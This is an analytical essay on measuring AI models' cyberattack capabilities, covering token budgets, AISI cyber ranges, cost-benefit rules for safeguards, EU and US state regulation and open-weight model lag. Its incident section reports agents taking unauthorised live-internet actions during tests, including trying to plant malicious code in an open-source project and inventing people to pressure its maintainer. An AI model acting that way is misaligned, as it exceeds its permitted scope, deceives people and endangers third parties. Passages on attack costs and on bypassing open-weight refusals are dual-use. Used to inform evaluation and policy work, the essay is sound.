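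GPT-6 Astra probably needed even more tokens. If its average price per token was the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, its median run used about 187 million. That figure is uncertain because the two models may have different prices, but GPT-6 Astra's longer running time also suggests that it used more tokens. On that estimate, more than half of its successful runs would have counted as failures under the 100-million-token cap AISI used on its earlier ranges, even though OpenAI had already declared the model Critical.

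GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs the model made or how many tokens each run could use. The older model is clearly weaker on this range. But if it needs about three times as many tokens per success, as Irregular's cost estimate suggests, it would reach any token limit much earlier in the task. Its lack of successes is good evidence of what it can do within AISI's budget, but weaker evidence of what it could do with a larger one.

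At $2.30 per million tokens, these runs also cost more than ten times as much per token as AISI's earlier capture-the-flag runs. A novice with $100 couldn't pay for a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, but could pay for the fastest run twice. A criminal group with $50,000 could pay for almost 300 median runs.

### Conditions that made the range easier

AISI meant the models to start by breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, but a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach the protected servers directly. They therefore started from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no passwords. The results show what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but not whether they can reach those systems from outside. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test both starting positions.

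The range had automated endpoint protection, but no security team watched the network and no human or AI responded to alarms. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent team plenty of time to notice an intruder and cut it off. The lack of defenders matters more because Irregular found that Astra was no better at evasion than its predecessor. According to Diario TI, the NCSC warned that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

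The simulation lacked some protections. AISI had turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows features that isolate sensitive data, because it didn't work well there. One of these features, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets. Without it, some steps may have been easier in a test about stealing a password hash. The systems also had only the security updates available before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

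OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off as well, as is common in capability tests, so the runs don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the models.

The network was small and had no real employees, and the goal of obtaining one password hash was narrow. The network lacked the cloud services that most companies use, but it also lacked the old and forgotten equipment that often gives attackers an easy way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

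The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. That is right about the models' ability. They already solved the range every time, so any improvement would appear as cheaper or faster attacks, or as success on a harder network. But the result isn't a floor on their success rate against real companies, because a live security team or a proper barrier at the edge of the network could bring that rate well below 100%, and the Zero Energy results can't show how far.

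### How the National Cyber Security Centre responded

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or can evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security he commonly sees.

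He expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months. Four to six months after GPT-6 Astra's release would be between January and March. AISI's earlier work gives some reason to doubt this exact timing. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 tests, and when AISI reported that the gap had narrowed, it cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have made another jump since then.

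An attacker can run an open-weight model without OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring, so Haigh's advice is for the organisations that could be attacked. He told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install security updates within hours instead of days, and monitor continuously for intruders. He said old systems that nobody can update or monitor should be taken offline, and until then their owners should assume that someone may already have broken in. Haigh acknowledged that this advice isn't new, but said it has become more urgent.

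## How should a developer decide when the ceiling is uncertain?

OpenAI could base its decision on Astra's successes against hardened targets. The decision is harder when a developer has only a score below the threshold and a guess at how much a larger budget would raise that score.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that would succeed at least 40% of the time for a criminal group spending 100 million tokens per run. It has tested the model from AISI's illustration with up to 10 million tokens, where it succeeds 17.5% of the time. Extending the line gives 35% at 100 million. The developer thinks this forecast has a standard deviation of six points, which means the true rate has about a two-in-three chance of lying within six points of it. (The threshold and the error are invented.) The developer could follow any of four rules:

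| Act when | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The measured score crosses the threshold | 17.5% against 40% | No new safeguards |
| The estimated ceiling crosses it | 35% against 40% | No new safeguards |
| The developer can't rule out a crossing | Upper bound of 45% against 40% | Safeguards |
| The estimate reaches an earlier alert level | 35% against 30% | Prepare safeguards, test further |

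The measured score, which Anterola and colleagues' minimum standard uses, is the easiest to audit, but it depends on the test budget. AISI therefore wants developers and policymakers to have accurate estimates of the ceiling instead. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does when assessing the risk, so its tests need to err on the side of caution.

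Acting on the best estimate of the ceiling isn't very cautious, because the estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. If the true ceiling is exactly at the threshold, a developer following this rule will wrongly place it below the threshold about half the time.

The third rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic applied it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI has made similar precautionary decisions about cyber capabilities. The burden is hard to meet because no number of failed runs can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the developer has to argue from the shape of the curve and the likely error.

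### How early should an alert come?

An alert level gives the developer time to prepare. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run early-warning tests often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. If a model reached the alert level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as running more precise tests.

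In the current version of Google DeepMind's framework, the alert is meant to come early enough that the model won't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls this gap a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often, or move the alert, if progress makes the buffer too small. It doesn't give the buffer's size in its description of the tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the new version better overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

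A developer can calculate a buffer from the rate of progress. If it measures models by time horizon, then:

alert level = threshold / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The lead time is the wait until the next test plus the time it takes to get safeguards ready. Take the invented 40-hour threshold again, with tests every two months and four months to prepare, so that the lead time is six months. AISI's three estimates of the doubling time then give very different alert levels:

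| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 17 hours |
| July, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 4–7 times | 6–10 hours |
| July, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 13–24 times | 1.7–3.2 hours |

The best models in July had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. A developer who had set the alert from the February trend would have received no alert, although on the July trend the threshold was about two months away. The trend and the score therefore need to be measured with the same token budget. Even then, a buffer can fail when progress jumps, as AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

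METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a company tried out the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, measured its buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to set its alarms to go off about a sixfold increase before the dangerous level. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model shouldn't have been able to pass from safe to dangerous between two tests.

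A buffer in training compute doesn't account for someone running the finished model for longer. If an attacker uses 25 times as many tokens, the model's effective compute stays the same. Anthropic also tested every three months, which partly accounted for better tools and fine-tuning.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with judgement, in a policy it has since rewritten again. A fourfold increase still triggered full testing, as did six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Staff would forecast whether results were likely to improve before the next round of tests. Unless the company could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Such forecasts could in principle account for larger token budgets, but outsiders can check them much less easily than a fixed factor of six.

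### Weighing the two mistakes

How cautious a rule should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A developer that adds safeguards pays their cost, C, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that doesn't add them pays nothing if the model is below the threshold, but an unprotected crossing causes a loss, L. If the probability of crossing is p, the expected loss is p × L. Safeguards are worth their cost when:

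p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and crossing the danger threshold without them would cause $1 billion in damage. The safeguards cost 5% as much as the damage, so the developer should add them whenever the probability of crossing is above 5%. In the example, the forecast of 35% with a six-point error implies a 22% chance that the true rate is above the 40% threshold. The expected loss without safeguards is about $220 million, more than four times what they cost.

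The formula also shows when the other rules make sense. Acting only when the best estimate crosses the threshold means acting when p is above 50%. That makes sense only if a crossing is at most twice as bad as adding the safeguards, which few people would say of attacks on hospitals or power grids. Requiring 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold means acting when p is above 5%, provided the error estimate is right. That makes sense if a crossing is 20 times as bad as adding the safeguards.

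Real safeguards don't prevent all the damage. If they prevent only half, the developer should act above 10% instead of 5%.

The developer should also count only damage that wouldn't have happened anyway. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. If such models already made three quarters of the damage possible, L would fall to $250 million and the developer would act only above 20%. This reasoning is sound for one company, but every company can make the same argument about the others, so the first unprotected release would lower the standard for everybody.

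A more basic problem is that the developer pays C while other people suffer most of L. A company that counted only its own losses might put L at $100 million and act only above a 50% probability. So it makes sense for someone outside the company to have a say in the ratio.

### Whose budget?

The 22% applies to a group that can spend 100 million tokens per run. Here are the same forecast and the same error for other attackers, with tokens at 20 cents per million:

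| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Forecast success rate | Chance that the true rate is above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | 4.8% |
| 100 million | $20 | 35% | 22% |
| 200 million | $40 | 41% | 55% |

The model and the test results are the same in every row. A developer that assumes $10 per run can just about justify releasing the model without new safeguards, while one that assumes $20 can't. That difference is too small to matter to any criminal group. A developer should therefore write down the attacker's budget before it tests, so that it can't later pick the row that gives the answer it wants.

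When the probability that the true rate exceeds 40% is close to the level that justifies safeguards, more testing is usually the best use of money. About 250 independent runs at 100 million tokens would cut the sampling error to three percentage points and cost about $5,000. If the measured rate came out at 33%, the probability of exceeding 40% would drop to 1%, and the developer could save $50 million. If the rate came out at 37%, the probability would be 16%, and the safeguards would be worth their cost. AISI's open-source tool optstop allocates test compute similarly, continuing where uncertainty is high and stopping where an estimate is precise or stable enough.

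### When does a finding expire?

A finding that a model is below a threshold applies only to a particular attacker at particular prices. If token prices halve, $10 per run buys an attacker twice as many tokens, and the probability rises from 4.8% to 22% (the second and third rows of the table).

Prices can fall by much more than half in one step. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with 95% off for text the model has already read, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Agents mostly re-read old text. Suppose an agent re-reads 48.5 million tokens in a 50-million-token run, takes in 1 million new ones and writes half a million. The run costs about $12 with the discount and $104 without it. A company that introduced such a discount would give attackers almost nine times as many tokens for their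 money, which corresponds to 17 points in AISI's illustration.

Better scaffolds have a similar effect. If someone publishes one that adds five percentage points to the model's success rate, the probability for the $10 attacker rises from 4.8% to about 20%. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that gains of this size can be cheap.

Wider access mostly increases L. If only vetted defenders can use a model, a crossing might cause $100 million in damage instead of $1 billion, so the developer could accept a probability of up to 50%. The same model, with the same 22% probability, could therefore be released as it is to defenders but not to the public. Google DeepMind allows for this. It may skip the full assessment for a small group of trusted testers if it judges the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a critical level. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),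 the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before outsiders get it.

Changes to the model itself are the most obvious reason to test again. Google DeepMind checks its models for important changes after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment when a new version has gained abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk. But a price cut or a new public scaffold doesn't change the model, so developers need separate triggers for those. They could state the conditions in the finding itself, for example "below the threshold for attackers spending up to $10 per run, at September's prices, with the scaffolds available then", so that anyone could see when it had lapsed.

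### Would every model count as dangerous?

If developers must consider large budgets and can't rule anything out, critics can fairly worry that every new model will end up above the danger threshold. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI has treated one release after another as High since February 2026, and Google can't rule out various thresholds in its safety assessment of Argon, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

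But developers can still rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as long as someone has specified the attacker's budget. If the model in the example were 15 points weaker at every budget, the forecast at 100 million tokens would be 20%, and the chance of a true rate above 40% would be well under 1%.

It's also possible that most new models really are above the threshold. The label would then no longer distinguish between them, but it would still serve its main purpose of ensuring that each one gets safeguards. A developer that needs finer distinctions can add a higher level, as OpenAI did with Critical.

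### Capability is not risk

Murray and colleagues' objection, that harm also depends on the attackers and the defences, applies to all four rules. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that success in one setting also does not reliably predict success in another.

The formula can account for better defences by lowering L. If they prevented half of the damage, L would fall to $500 million and the developer would act if the probability were above 10%. The probability in the example is 22%, so the developer would still act. The defences would have to prevent more than three quarters of the damage to change the decision.

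They might do that for some targets, but a developer who relies on this should have evidence for it, and tests on undefended cyber ranges can't provide that evidence. The developer can also control its own safeguards but can't improve other people's defences. So capability is a reasonable trigger for safeguards even though it's a poor measure of expected harm.

### What false alarms cost defenders

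Safeguards that block attackers also hinder people who fix software. This is the most serious harm from being too cautious, and C should include it. If losing the tool for a few months cost defenders another $50 million, the developer in the example should act above 10% instead of 5%.

Companies can reduce that downside by giving defenders access first. Google initially offered Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that they got it without the usual guardrails. Defenders outside such a programme can still use other models. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own systems, all found problems worth patching, and AISI believes any recent model is likely to be useful for this.

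Waiting has drawbacks, however. According to The Indian Express, Google says Argon found a flaw that other frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Vetted programmes probably suit large security teams better than small hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software. These are good reasons to widen access quickly once safeguards work, but weaker reasons to release a model without them.

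### Harm during the test

The discussion so far assumes that testing is safe, but a model near a threshold can do damage before the tester has a result. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes how this happened in its own laboratory.

AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because someone was vigilant.

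Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions. That rate isn't a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions that help a tester find a model's ceiling also made the incident possible. AISI had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The misbehavior began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July through its general security monitoring. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

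AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Decisions about how to test a model can become outdated, just as decisions about whether to release it can.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had tightened control over internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments. In its August report, AISI had said the new monitoring should be able to block an action as it happens, and that it would check whether agents can solve each task by the intended route.

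OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems to see whether the barriers hold. On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include letting agents reach only approved network addresses, and starting or resuming a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is another reason to use alert levels, because a developer needs to know that a model may be dangerous before running the test that would prove it.

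Tighter controls can make the results less informative. Real attackers have internet access, and an agent tested without it may fail at a task it could complete if it could download a tool or look something up. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic, but when a contained agent fails, the tester should allow for the possibility that its ceiling might be higher outside the laboratory.

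## What do regulators require, and could they use capability curves?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess dangerous capabilities and disclose something about the results. The EU's rules address how much effort developers should put into testing, while the state laws mostly cover what developers must publish and let them set their own test budgets.

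### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

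Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. The rule is sensible for test budgets because a small budget is enough for a very weak model but not for one that is still improving when its tokens run out.

The code's appendix on evaluations is more specific. It says testers should elicit the model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, for instance by adjusting how much compute the model uses in a run. They should also have enough compute for long and repeated runs. The appendix gives no number of tokens or runs, so a developer and a regulator could still disagree about what is enough.

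Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which can mislead if the test budget is small. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, gives an example. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, so a tester who stopped both models early would have judged them equal. GLM-5.2 then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

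Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can request information, seek access to a model and have a model recalled. With access, the Commission could run its own tests at whatever budget it chose instead of relying on the developer's tests.

### Three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law aims to make developers more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report. These reports summarise capabilities, risk-assessment results and third-party evaluations,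 according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months.

None of these duties sets a test budget. A developer can report a 5% success rate without saying how many tokens its model could use.

A company's duty to comply with its own framework could still matter a lot. If a company wrote in its framework that it tests every model with 100 million tokens and 59 runs, it would have to do so. Unfortunately, this duty also gives the company a reason to write something vaguer.

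New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same core template as California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act's main requirements, as listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, take effect in January 2027 and don't include a minimum testing budget. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises about testing, but has little to check if the company promised only "appropriate" effort.

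Test budgets could enter these laws through technical standards. In California, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, according to the news organisation CalMatters. So if a standards body published a format for reporting test budgets, developers there would have to explain what they did about it. The effect would be weaker in Illinois, where the Act encourages but doesn't require disclosures that meet industry best practice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

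The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the obvious body to write such a standard. CAISI can't impose a test budget on developers, but it tests models and publishes the results. Federal requirements could also replace parts of the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict, for example on audits.

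### Reporting a curve

A regulator could require developers to report four facts with every headline score: the success rate at several budgets, which would be the same for all developers; the attacker the test assumes; whether success was still rising at the largest budget; and the number of runs. For AISI's illustration, the disclosure might read: "The success rate was 5% at 2 million tokens, 17.5% at 10 million and 30% at 50 million, and was still rising by 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the budget. The test assumed the attacker was a criminal group without expert help, and it included 355 runs."

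AISI already publishes most of this for The Last Ones. Its chart shows the average number of steps at every budget up to 100 million tokens and the spread between the best and worst runs. A dashed line at 10 million tokens marks the point where some models have fewer runs.

Shared budgets would let outsiders compare models, but the same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could buy 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So disclosures should give the budget in dollars as well as tokens.

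Developers could game a capability curve by flattening it, for example by limiting the number of turns or using very easy tasks. A regulator who accepted a flat curve as proof of safety would reward bad tests. Developers should therefore also report how many tasks remained unsolved and how the failed runs ended.

A curve can also look flat by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate rises by 5.4 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. With ten runs, there is a 57% chance that none succeeds in that stretch, which makes the curve look flat. With 100 runs, the chance is below 1%. A developer that wanted a flat curve could make very few runs, so "no longer rising" should count only when there are enough runs to have detected a rise.

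Developers could abuse the choice of attacker in a different way, by assuming a novice with $100 and ignoring everyone else. The regulator could prevent this by naming the attackers itself, but it would have to describe their tools and skill as well as their budget.

The number of runs is the hardest of the four to dispute, but only if developers report every run. A company could discard runs it judged faulty, or count suspected cheating in whichever way suited it. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended greatly on how cheating was scored. Developers should set rules for excluding runs and scoring cheating before testing, and let an auditor see the excluded runs.

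### What would it cost, and what would it give away?

At AISI's prices, the computing for five runs on each capture-the-flag task and ten runs of The Last Ones would cost less than $5,000 in total, which is negligible for almost any company able to train a leading model.

Building good private tasks and paying people to read transcripts costs much more, and this would hurt small developers most. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They worried that the Act's threshold, a fixed amount of training compute, would soon cover many more. A regulator could reduce the burden by starting with a short, easy test and requiring a full curve only for models that pass it. Government institutes could also run the harder tests, so small companies wouldn't have to build their own.

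Publishing a curve gives attackers some help, because they can use it to work out roughly what an attack costs, how long to let an agent run before giving up, and which model is the best value. But AISI's published charts already contain much of this information, and anyone can measure an open-weight model themselves. Detailed results are far more dangerous, since a transcript of a successful run may contain a working attack.

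The sensible approach is for developers to publish the overall curve and give task-level results only to regulators and auditors. The Illinois Act allows for this. It exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's annual report may not include anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. Outsiders would have to rely on the auditor for the details, but that is still better than relying on the developer.

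### The test of Kimi K3

Regulators have the least room for error with open-weight models, because nobody can take the weights back after people have downloaded them. The government test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how testing can work in the short time before the weights are released. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

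The institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 browser flaws, and The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. They tested the leading American models with external safeguards switched off. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
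| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access.

This was good work for a week, and it came close to the reporting standard above. It gave the budget and the number of runs for the range, and listed the ways the range is easier than a real network. It did not give a token limit for ExploitBench or report whether K3 was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

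With only ten runs, K3's one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. That success would have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards under Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum standard. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and after that it could not impose safeguards on every user.

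The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, defenders can use that time to fix the vulnerabilities that closed models find. K3 averaged about as many steps on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers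 say* reports NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and The Decoder reports an estimate from Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, 2.5 million tokens | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, cyber ranges, 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Several | 5.7 |

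AISI's two estimates suggest that open-weight models fall further behind on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the same pattern. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months old. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

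Other tests have found almost no gap. Anthropic made 410 attempts to exploit the flaws in ExploitBench with each of two models. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview 56 times, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. The total doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 exploits a few flaws reliably or many occasionally, so a disclosure should also give the number of tasks solved at least once. In November the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. DeepSeek reached 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model reached 81% at $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

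Measuring the lag in months also assumes that everyone has the same token budget. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. At Lyptus' rate of progress, one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much, a user can more than make up for the lag by using five times as many tokens. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is a reason to doubt that open-weight models always benefit that much.

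### A release that nobody can undo

When the developer of a closed model finds that it set the test budget too low, it can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. AISI points out that open-weight developers lose these options permanently. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

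Later users also choose the budget. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 $1,000 worth of compute. The model examined security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, worked out the underlying flaws in Firefox, and built an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The attack worked on six recent Firefox releases. A test capped at $10 per run would have revealed little about this danger.

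The regulator therefore needs to know what an open-weight model could do over its whole life, not only at today's prices. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on a $10 run, as in AISI's illustration, and the price of running it halves every year. After three years, $10 buys eight times as many tokens, and the success rate is about 46%. Better scaffolds and further training, which this estimate leaves out, would raise the success rate further.

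Moonshot has tried to reduce the danger before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering, though nobody outside the company has verified this. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in cyber ability but did not reverse it. A capability curve for each version would show whether the gap between them lasts as the token budget grows. If success rose as it does in AISI's illustration, a user could close a gap of 9.5 points with a little over three times as many tokens. A user could also train the model on the missing material.

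Strict rules for open-weight models would limit their benefits. Organisations can run these models privately and cheaply, and Moonshot argues that they help people secure older software that gets little attention. These benefits are a reason to allow a release when the evidence supports it, but they don't make a low-budget test more informative.

### Should evaluators choose the budget themselves?

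The best argument against writing a minimum token budget into law is that it would soon be too low. A minimum of 10 million tokens would have seemed generous in 2025. By late 2026, a company that tested with only that many would probably have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to solve Zero Energy. Companies also tend to treat a legal minimum as all they need to do.

A good evaluator can adapt the testing to the model. If the first long runs succeed, more may be unnecessary, and if they all fail while the agent is still making progress, the evaluator can extend them. AISI's planned minimum informative budgets would differ between models and tasks for this reason. A rigid rule might also have prevented the institutes from assessing K3, because they couldn't run their full set of tests before the planned release.

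But evaluators' judgement is of little use if nobody can inspect it, and published results often leave out the token limit. Regulators can let evaluators choose the main test budget but require them to report it, along with the number of runs and the shape of the curve. Testing at a few small shared budgets as well would keep results comparable, and the regulator could revise those budgets every year without a new law.

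For open-weight models, a regulator should go further and require a waiting period between the hosted launch and the release of the weights. Moonshot already left 11 days for K3 and planned the same for K3.1 Pro. Eleven days would be enough for a serious test, because 59 full-length runs of The Last Ones take about four days with a fast connection to the model. The developer would have to provide that connection.
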